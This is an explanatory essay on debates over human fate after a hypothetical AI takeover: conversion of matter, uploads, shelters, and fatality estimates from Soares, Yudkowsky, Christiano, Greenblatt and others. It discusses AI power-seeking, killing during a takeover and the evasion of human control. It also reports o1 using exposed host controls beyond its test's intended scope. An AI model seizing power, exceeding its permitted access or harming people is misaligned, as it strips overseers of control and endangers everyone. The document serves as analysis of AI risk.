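# Preserving Human Minds or Converting Their Matter: Outcomes After an AI Takeover

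## Outcomes for people after an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power over the world, against their builders' intentions. Since the 1990s, writers have disagreed about what would then happen to people. Some expect everyone to die because the AI would put the matter and energy that sustain people to other uses. Others expect it to keep people alive using few of its resources, or to preserve their minds in digital form. No AI takeover has happened, so the arguments are based on physics and on guesses about what goals an AI would have.

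The AI in these arguments is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice or malfunction, because developers shape an AI's behaviour with examples and feedback, and a goal that produced good behaviour in training may produce quite different behaviour once the AI has more power. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sets a fairly strict test for takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The AIs must go egregiously against their developers' intentions, no other group of humans may control them, and they must end up with effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations. The test excludes cases where the AIs bought their power from humans and largely kept to the deal, and cases where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of power.

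### Why so many goals call for matter and energy

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine far cleverer than any human whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The choice of paperclips hardly matters, because an AI that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, an AI that wants to protect itself can use more defences, and both need metal and power. Even an AI whose goal has a natural stopping point may seek more resources, since it will finish a hard calculation sooner on more hardware. This tendency of agents with different final goals to converge on the same means is usually called instrumental convergence, and it has exceptions. Greenblatt allows that some AIs might not care about rapid growth, or might dislike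 change for its own sake. But he adds that where several AIs share power, only some of them need to want an industrial expansion for it to start, unless the rest bargain or fight to stop it.

Conversion happens if that expansion reaches people. The AI then uses the things that keep them alive, or the material of their bodies, for something else, such as computers.

### What it would take to upload a person

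An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a person's mind run as software built from a detailed scan of the brain. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the language the program is written in can do this without understanding the program itself. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. An engineer would need a good model of how each kind of unit responds to its neighbours, and a record of every unit and connection in the brain being copied. The modelled units should then react together as the original brain did, even if nobody knows how thought arises from them.

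Present methods of mapping a brain destroy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. Modellers fit equations to the resulting map, using recordings from living brains where they have them. By the time of the report, researchers had finished this kind of map for adult fruit flies. In humans, they had imaged about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Researchers also don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, or how to infer what a neuron does from its wiring. Every outcome that involves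 uploads assumes that an AI solves these problems, which one able to take over the world might do quickly.

### The outcomes, from the most costly to the AI to the least

At one end of the range of outcomes, the AI leaves the Earth habitable. People keep their bodies, their homes and the living world around them, but lose their say over the future. The AI cannot let waste heat from its industry boil the oceans or let its machines consume the biosphere, so it must build more in space, which mostly just delays it. One commenter in the online discussion of Greenblatt's *Notes* pictured it starting from the Moon and then Mercury.

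The AI could instead wreck the Earth but keep its inhabitants alive. In that discussion, Greenblatt suggested that industry might grow at full speed until it could build shelters, pause as needed while machines gathered people into them, and then finish wrecking the planet. People would keep their bodies and memories, but they would live in an artificial habitat on whatever terms the AI set. The AI would have to build and supply the shelters, though Greenblatt expects the pause to set it back more.

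If the AI keeps people only as running uploads, they also lose their bodies. An accurate emulation would have the person's memories and character and would go on having new thoughts, though whether it would be the same person is disputed. The AI must reach and scan everyone before they die, and then keep computers running for them. Uploads would also need a connection to a world, since Hanson expected an upload without one to go mad or attempt suicide. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) guessed that a simulated body and surroundings would take up far more storage than the mind itself. Greenblatt still expects uploads to burden the AI less than shelters, and shelters less than sparing the Earth. The difference between uploads and shelters may be small, because both require the AI to wait while its machines round people up.

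Storing a scan requires the same scanning as running an upload, but afterwards it needs only a medium that holds the data. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the steps towards emulation. The lowest are a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts, neither of which they regarded as an emulation. Well above these is software that behaves like one particular brain and retains most of its memories and skills. A stored scan belongs on the lower steps because it has no experiences and preserves only the possibility of building an upload of the person later. Moravec pointed out that a thousand years on a passive storage medium may seem like no time at all to a digital mind, but this is reassuring only if someone eventually runs it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that people paused until the AI meets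 aliens who value them are effectively dead, because such a meeting is so unlikely. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever resumes is a death, but thought that an AI with any motive to run uploads would do so, because running some of them takes so few resources.

An AI might also have a preference about humans that it could satisfy without the existing humans. Another commenter compared this to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site imagined crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work around the clock. Such substitutes could look convincing and still preserve very little. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, because it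 has learned the brain's output and not the processes behind it. An AI that wanted substitutes could make whichever kind took the fewest resources. It might make a great many of them, but the resources it used would not help any living person.

In the last outcome, the AI converts everything and nobody survives. It uses no resources on people and does not delay its work for them. It could also convert matter beyond the Earth. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes "star lifting", in which a civilisation or an AI pulls hydrogen out of a star and fuses it in a reactor that wastes less of the energy.

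A real takeover could combine several of these outcomes. Greenblatt distinguishes three kinds of harm: deaths during the takeover, when killing people makes it easier to seize or hold power; deaths during the industrial expansion that follows; and harm that the AI actively wants to do. An AI might kill most people during the takeover and shelter the survivors during the expansion.

### When survival counts as death

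Whether "everyone dies" is true of some of these outcomes depends on what death means. Under Greenblatt's definition, which does not depend on what happens to the body, an upload is not a death if the person consented to it or would be fine with it on reflection. It is a death if they would reject it even on reflection, for example because they strongly dislike what happens afterward. Greenblatt also counts drastic alteration without informed consent as death if the person would consider the change about as bad as dying or if it makes them an extremely different person. The *Notes* gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it highly.

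Compared with the ordinary bodily meaning, this is more lenient in one place and stricter in another:

| What the AI does | If death is the end of the body | Under Greenblatt's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters people and leaves their minds alone | Alive | Alive |
| Shelters people and rewires them to approve of it | Alive | Dead |
| Runs uploads of people who accept this on reflection | Dead | Alive |
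| Runs uploads of people who would reject it | Dead | Dead |
| Stores scans and never runs them | Dead | Dead |

Suppose an AI scans every person on Earth, destroys their bodies and runs the uploads in pleasant surroundings. If death means the destruction of the body, everyone has died. Under Greenblatt's definition, only the people who would object after thinking it over have died, and that might be most of humanity or hardly anyone.

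Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead, in the sense just given, within 300 years. Even one person willingly living on as an upload would prevent it. People who make an informed choice to stop existing, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, do not count towards extinction. Greenblatt does not count as survivors any humans the AI might create later with no real descent from people now living, so an AI that killed everyone and then simulated an unrelated humanity would still have caused an extinction.

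Some commenters objected to the test of reflection. One thought that most people would choose uploading if they thought it through, but that with their present beliefs most would consider it closer to death. The same commenter doubted that consent means much when the AI has manoeuvred people into a choice between uploading and dying. Another expected many religious people to prefer an ordinary death. Greenblatt replied that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not greatly change the estimate in the *Notes* that about half of the people alive would die, because an AI willing to keep uploads could keep bodies with few extra resources. That may be right about the totals, but individual cases remain difficult because nobody can know beforehand what a person would accept on reflection, and after a takeover the AI would decide.

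### How the idea of conversion developed

In Moravec's 1992 essay, the matter of the universe turns into computers without a takeover. Robots spread into space until unclaimed territory runs short. Competition then rewards those that do more with the matter they already have, until nearly all of it is computing or storing data. Human minds survive as software but do badly, because they must compete with leaner artificial minds when trading for memory and processing time. To save these resources, they give up their simulated bodies and then replace parts of their thinking, until what remains is, in Moravec's view, no longer human.

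In 1999, Billy Brown wrote on an internet mailing list that he doubted a machine which had rapidly made itself superintelligent would care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms." Bostrom replied in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that if the machine is better off with our atoms, "however slightly", then everyone could be dead, unless its makers have ensured that it is ethical. Brown answered that moving matter in bulk would seem agonisingly slow to a mind running a trillion times faster than ours. He thought such a mind would sooner leave for a custom-made reality or a place with extreme physical conditions, such as the surface of a neutron star. Much of this depends on physics that may not exist, and Brown also assumed that a fast mind would be impatient.

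Another version, described in the Alignment Forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, may go back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The entry cites a longer treatment in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Bostrom published his paperclip example in 2003.

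The sentence that people now quote most comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can "use for something else." The passage concerns an AI that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system because it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Just before this line, Yudkowsky says that the rearrangement is fatal if the AI chooses without regard to the effects on existing things such as people, and the line depends on that condition.

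In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky later answered a question much like Brown's, about why an AI would not simply blast off and leave humanity alone. He replied that it could if it wanted to, but that using up the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface as it left would let it colonise the universe slightly earlier. The argument was now about energy and lost time rather than atoms. He also agreed that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but maintained that getting an AI to care even that much is basically the same problem as getting it to care completely.

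## The view that an indifferent AI would use everything, including people

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI could kill everyone without wanting to harm them. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Shortly before their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The argument requires that the AI be indifferent to what happens to people and that it want more than it can get without disturbing them.

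### Soares's steps from indifference to extinction

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, answers a series of questions from an imaginary doubter. He starts with the energy stored in living things. Animals live on it by eating plants and each other, and an AI could burn the same material to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Probes that leave later can reach fewer galaxies because the universe is expanding. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day, though he warns that he has not done the calculation for years.

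The doubter then asks why the AI would harvest so small a store when it could mine asteroids. Soares replies that it can do both, and that an indifferent AI will harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses. The logic is sound, but the gain is tiny. His figure for the biosphere's energy, ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, is what the whole Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere could matter to the AI only early on, before it had much equipment in space, and the machines harvesting forests then could have been building something else.

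Soares's argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting anyone's body. An AI that wanted a great deal of energy would probably build a Dyson swarm, a set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Soares expects the Earth to freeze then. It might not freeze, because a swarm has to get rid of the energy it absorbs, and one closer to the Sun than the Earth is could send much of that energy outward as infrared. But plants can't grow on infrared, so people would run out of food.

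*The Problem* (2025), a statement by MIRI, describes a quicker route to the same result. If machines copy themselves exponentially, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes much of Soares's post, also considers the by-products of rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than the swarm.

Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch all of them forever or secure everything it owns against a future rival. One commenter objected that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That seems right for an AI that already controls the planet, though perhaps not for one still fighting for control.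 But an indifferent AI has no reason to guard people if killing them takes even fewer resources, so the objection helps only if something else makes the AI want to keep them.

### The Sun's light and Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) addresses a claim he often heard from effective accelerationists, who favour building AI as fast as possible. They reasoned that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

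The Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. If the AI left a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth, it would lose that fraction of the sunlight it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who could use it.

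Readers objected that Arnault does spend money on other people. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune. Giving at random would not help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

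Yudkowsky does not dispute that keeping humanity alive would take little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so he calculates that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth, would keep everyone's body going. An AI could sustain people even in a small solar system if it wanted them alive, but without that desire it would have no reason to spare them, however large the solar system was.

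This refutes the claim about the size of the solar system, which was all Yudkowsky meant it to do, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would be indifferent. It also helps the other side, since an AI that gains so little from taking the Earth's light would need only a weak reason to leave it.

### Whether any AI would want all the sunlight

The argument also assumes that at least one AI would go on collecting energy until none was left. Yudkowsky calls this an "implicit lemma" and defends it mainly by pointing to the companies that build AI. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. In his view, an easygoing AI cannot cure cancer, so there will always be more profit in one that tries harder.

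His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had left the controls of the host machine exposed. It used them to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky argues that nobody had to train this persistence separately, because training a model to notice its errors and try other approaches already produces it. However, o1 was working hard on a task that people set, so the example does not show that a model would want a star's energy output.

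To close that gap, he gives two more technical arguments. The first is that an AI content with "good enough" might build an assistant that never stops, since that too would achieve a good enough result. The second is that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, probably at least one of them can always be satisfied a little better with more energy, and that one want would be enough to justify a Dyson swarm.

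In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that arguments of this kind prove enough. He grants that power would help with many goals, but says it doesn't follow that agents with those goals would seek power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

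An indifferent AI has no such values to hold it back, so the bank example bears on whether an AI would be indifferent in the first place. Thorstad thinks the case for such extreme misalignment is weak. The known examples of AIs learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Language models, by contrast, understand moral reasons well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because an AI can know what people consider wrong without caring about it. But Thorstad is right that a slightly wrong goal need not be catastrophic, as in his example of an AI that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea.

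### Horses, cows and human workers

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, one of the online answers that accompany the book, argues that people are unlikely to survive an indifferent AI by being useful to it, because "happy, healthy, free people" are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design many AI minds that differ from each other more than people do and use less energy.

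The argument's strength comes from how much "happy, healthy, free" requires. An AI that needs zinc would look for the most efficient way to get it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that involved people with good lives. The argument is weaker for the period before the AI has machines that can do everything people do.

Soares argues that humans have not taken cows apart for their materials partly because nobody can yet turn those materials into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses exist because some people like them. In the same way, Soares expects an AI to trade with people only until it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner or a machine it doesn't have to pay. Even useful animals may live badly. A student's summary,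 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (Dineen, 2026), reports that the book makes this point with chickens, which people still breed in great numbers because they have found no better way to produce the meat.

Some optimists answer with the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in the nineteenth century. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with hot dogs and buns:

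| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, although Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

Yudkowsky points out that this arithmetic assumes both sets of workers go on existing. A horse's work may still be worth something after the invention of the car, but if it is worth less than the horse's hay, the owner is better off without the horse. The post *on comparative advantage and agi* similarly notes that the law of comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage people can live on.

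*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out the deeper problem that Ricardo's model assumes each side can refuse to trade and be left alone, a choice horses never had. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese gained from this would have depended on the ruler. A superintelligence that can take the land and sunlight, or force people to work, does not need to offer them a bargain they would accept.

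### When a selfish AI would trade

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, agrees that power makes a difference but thinks theft is less likely than it sounds. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he models an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. If it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it, for example with fines or limits on its electricity.

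The AI does best if it steals and escapes punishment, less well if it trades, and worst if the humans punish it, so it has to predict whether they will. They will punish theft only if doing so would harm them less than tolerating it. The AI trades if it expects punishment and steals otherwise. After an AI takeover, when AIs hold effectively all power, punishing theft would harm the humans more than tolerating it, so the AI steals.

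Thompson then considers an AI too strong to punish. He finds that the result depends on whether people can move to the territory of a rival AI, how often the AI can take from them, and how much it values the future:

| People's position | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| They can move to a rival AI | Takes a little, so that they stay | Takes everything, and they leave |
| They cannot leave, and the AI can take from them repeatedly | Taxes them | Takes everything |
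| The AI has only one chance to take from them | Pays in advance for goods they have yet to make | Ignores them |

Taxing can bring the AI more than stealing over time because people who lose everything stop producing much. Suppose that stealing brings the AI 10 units of zinc now and 2 in each later period, while taxing brings 6 every period. Thompson's condition for taxing is δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where S is the first haul from stealing, s is each later haul, T is the tax, and δ is how much the AI values a unit next period relative to a unit now. With these numbers, the AI taxes if δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition because software has no natural lifespan. In the bottom row of the table, people protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal.

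All three rows assume that people make something the AI cannot get more efficiently without them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence has better uses for its processing power than making zinc. But it could build simple mining machines that need neither food nor farmland, much as people replaced horses with machines. A patient AI would have more reason to invest in them than an impatient one. The model also leaves out the value of the land and energy that people use while the AI ignores them, and an AI intent on conversion would want both.

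Competition between AIs may not protect people for long either. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another of the book's online answers, suggests that several AIs could cooperate with each other and exclude humans, perhaps by building a single successor together.

Thompson's conclusion briefly considers an AI that can supply itself and has no interest in what humans own. People might pay such an AI to limit its pollution. Soares's AI is indifferent to people but wants their resources, and it could take whatever they offered. Thompson's model therefore best fits a period when AIs still depend on human industry. No one knows how long that period would last, but it might give people time to bargain.

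### The limit Soares puts on his own argument

When commenters objected that an AI might care about people a little, Soares said his post did not address this. He added a note at the top saying that the post explains only why a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. In the comments, he acknowledged that this is not enough to show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also depends on the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all, and the post offers little more than suggestions for further reading in support of it.

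He conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he did not count as survival. He also found it plausible that an AI might save people's brain data to sell to aliens.

The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* likewise separates the claim that keeping people would be inefficient from the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The two are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares people to orangutans, whose forests humans clear because they want the land. But most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, so the comparison illustrates concern too weak to change what anyone does, rather than indifference. Christiano's main reply to Soares was that even very weak concern could be enough for an AI to spare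 people, because doing so would take so little of its resources.

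## The view that slight concern would keep people alive

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt accept that a truly indifferent AI with all the power would probably kill everyone, but they doubt the AI would be truly indifferent. In a 2023 comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. He argued that with so little to gain, even a tiny preference about whether people live or die would decide what the AI did. Greenblatt makes the same argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he expects that keeping people alive would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

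Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, sparing strangers, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI with this much concern would not be friendly in any ordinary sense. A reader of the version of the *Notes* on Redwood Research's site illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose the AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 and using a star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. It would then consider killing eight billion people as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to avoid killing them. But if it counts a star used by humans as a gain of only 10, it will never give them one unless they need it to survive.

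Greenblatt uses "slight concern" to mean that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however large they turned out to be. Some of his critics doubt that an advanced AI's concern would grow with its wealth in this way.

### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano's main reason is that the process that forms goals is messy. He suspects that most minds have a jumble of preferences rather than one simple goal, and he sees many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine the chance of such concern being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

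In another exchange with Soares, he compared AIs with humans, the only example so far of a highly intelligent mind. Evolution did not select people for kindness to powerless creatures, yet he thinks people would give such creatures more than a millionth of their resources. AI training has some advantages over evolution in producing kindness, because developers reward models for treating people well, and the models learn from text written by people who mostly value kindness. An AI with many separate preferences also has many chances to end up with a kind one, and training would do little to remove a preference that uses almost no resources.

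Christiano took seriously the counterargument that training might remove any kindness that serves no purpose. Evolution shaped human instincts before our ancestors were clever enough to work out when kindness benefited them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano answered that training would remove kindness only if kindness made the AI do worse in training. Developers who trained an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually get an unkind one.

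Greenblatt uses "kindness" to mean respect for what existing creatures want. He asked commenters to suppose that humans kept control of the future and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet instead of becoming computers. He then asked whether humans would do something to the aliens that the aliens considered as bad as death. Greenblatt thought AIs were reasonably likely to show similar restraint even if companies did only the alignment work they had commercial reasons to do. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn a general norm against trampling on other beings. Such a norm would protect existing humans, though it would not make an AI want to create new ones.

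Others thought this generalised from a single species. One replied to Greenblatt that if AIs had a decent chance of respecting the wishes of existing creatures, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Another argued that if weak concern came so easily, developers could simply amplify it. That doesn't follow, because a motive can be easy to produce in a weak form but very hard to make stronger than all the others.

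### Soares's reply

Like Yudkowsky, Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about people would be nearly as difficult as solving alignment altogether, if the concern has to last "in the limit of capability, under reflection". A model might show such concern today, but Soares is asking what would be left of it once the model had become far more capable and had thought through what it wanted. He refers readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not make it kind. The "fragility of value" is the idea that getting most of human values right but missing one part could still ruin the future.

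In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online answer accompanying their book, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because its good behaviour may have causes that stop working once it has many more options. They also doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever they read about. Humans do something like this, but Soares and Yudkowsky think it may be a quirk from peer pressure and a tribal past. They would also expect an AI's other preferences to distort any weak preference it acquired for free people getting what they want.

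The disagreement is partly about what an AI would have to get right for people to survive. Soares and Yudkowsky mostly describe how hard it is to make an AI want people to flourish, but survival requires less. Christiano argued that a person trying to help a weaker species would notice if the species hated the help and would try something else. An AI could do the same without a complete theory of what is good for people, but it would have to care about their objections, and neither side can show how likely that is.

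The reader who made up the star values had a different objection. If developers knew how to give an AI concern for people that survived superintelligence, they would probably have prevented the takeover too, so if a takeover happens, they probably failed to give the AI that concern. This reader gave only about a 1% chance that an AI that had taken over would care about people for their own sake, and at most 10 to 15% that it would have any reason to keep them, including trade with aliens. The argument works well against strong concern but less well against slight concern, because Christiano and Greenblatt expect slight concern to arise as a by-product of training, and an AI could care a little about people while wanting power much more.

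### How people could die anyway

Slight concern protects people only when the AI gives up very little by sparing them. During the takeover, it might have to give up much more. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might kill people to improve its chances of winning, or afterwards to keep its power. Failed attempts could also kill many people, for example by starting a pandemic. Greenblatt still expects most people to survive this stage on average, partly because human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Commenters objected that an AI, unlike coup leaders, would not need people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries also need very few of their citizens, but another commenter pointed out that those rulers fear sanctions if they commit mass murder.

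One commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war, since the weapons are already in place and do more harm to people than to machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also thought that an AI might do better to build up power quietly, because mass killing would provoke a stronger response. But this depends on how far ahead the AI is. Another commenter noted that people are safest if a single AI becomes so powerful so quickly that it has nothing to fear from them, but Greenblatt considers such a sudden jump unlikely.

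Christiano was more worried about war between AIs, which he considered the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all the AIs cooperate, they gain almost nothing by developing a few days faster. If they are fighting, an AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything. An AI that spared people might then lose the war, and slight concern would not be enough to protect them. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources because he thought one AI could more easily win decisively. If he is right, one of the main threats to people whom an AI cares about slightly is less likely.

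A race between AIs is also one of Greenblatt's three reasons why people might die in the industrial expansion even if the AI has some motive to save them. Another is impatience, since an AI that badly wants results this month may not accept a month's delay. Greenblatt notes that most impatient AIs would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people. The third is that the AI might never act on its motive. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work. This weakens Christiano's comparison with the causes people fund, because those causes usually have at least a few supporters who care about them a lot, and an AI would need some part of itself that played the same role.

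The remaining danger is that the AI might want to harm or change people. Humans are prominent in the training data, so an AI might end up with a preference about them that they would hate, such as wanting to rewire everyone. It might also harm them to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the state of the humans now alive. But that reasoning also counts against the AI wanting to keep those particular humans alive. Christiano acknowledged that a slight preference could be for or against human survival. He listed AIs that dislike humans, or that want the Earth in particular as a data centre, among the likelier causes of extinction, and considered all of these more likely than an AI that killed people because it did not care about them at all.

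### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt put rough probabilities on each of these dangers, assuming that a takeover has happened:

| What might happen | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small motive is not enough | 20% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The AI's wish to kill or alter people kills many of them | 8% |
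| The AI's wish to kill or alter people kills everyone | 4% |
| The takeover kills everyone, if expansion does not | 5% |

The first two rows give 0.85 × 0.80, or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to keep people alive. Greenblatt raises this slightly because he gives a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, and he thinks it would kill everyone in more than half of those cases.

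He puts the chance of extinction at 25%, rounded up from 23%, which is the sum of 15% from expansion, 4% from hostile or strange wishes and about 4% from the takeover. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, mostly in the takeover. The expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%. This figure averages very different outcomes, so it does not mean he expects half of humanity to die.

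All of these numbers are judgments. The most important is the 85% chance that the AI has a small motive to keep people alive, but Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss why it would have one, and he calls the post "pretty low-effort notes". The 85% includes cases where somebody else gives the AI something in return for keeping people alive. If we use the sceptical reader's 10 to 15% instead, the chance that a small motive saves people drops from about 70% to about 10%, and most of humanity probably dies.

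Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In a comment on the *Notes*, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, up from 25% for a large fraction, and the chance of something close to extinction at perhaps 25%. He also gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for people's own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them, though elsewhere in the discussion he had put the chance of enough kindness at roughly 50%. He did not give a new total, but if the new 25% for near-extinction refers to expansion alone, as the old 15% did, the same calculation gives about a 33% chance of extinction and expected deaths of about 56% of humanity.

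### Other people's estimates

In 2023, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered this to about 20% and gave a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. A change that large without new data suggests that these estimates are rough.

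The highest detailed estimate comes from Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. Writing in 2026, he said that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He expects very few deaths or nearly total ones, with little in between, and gives four reasons:

- People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back. They would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.
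- Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.
- Killing about half of humanity would take an unusual combination of power and intentions. Levin compares this with fatal airliner crashes, of which about half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.
- AIs that defy people today often seem to have lapsed into a delusional or malicious character. A future AI might therefore kill people even when this was costly and risky for itself.

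The first reason is a good objection to the idea that people would die without resisting while an AI built factories around them. It is weaker if the AI already controls every weapon and power station, as it would after a complete takeover. The airliner comparison is vivid, but nothing in an AI's choices obviously corresponds to the physics of a crash.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures must include futures without a takeover, since the average would otherwise be far below 89%. The average comes to 89% if every takeover falls into the first two groups and half of humanity dies, on average, in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. On that reading, Levin gives almost no probability to a takeover that kills almost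 nobody, which Greenblatt thinks could well happen. This disagreement accounts for much of the gap between their estimates.

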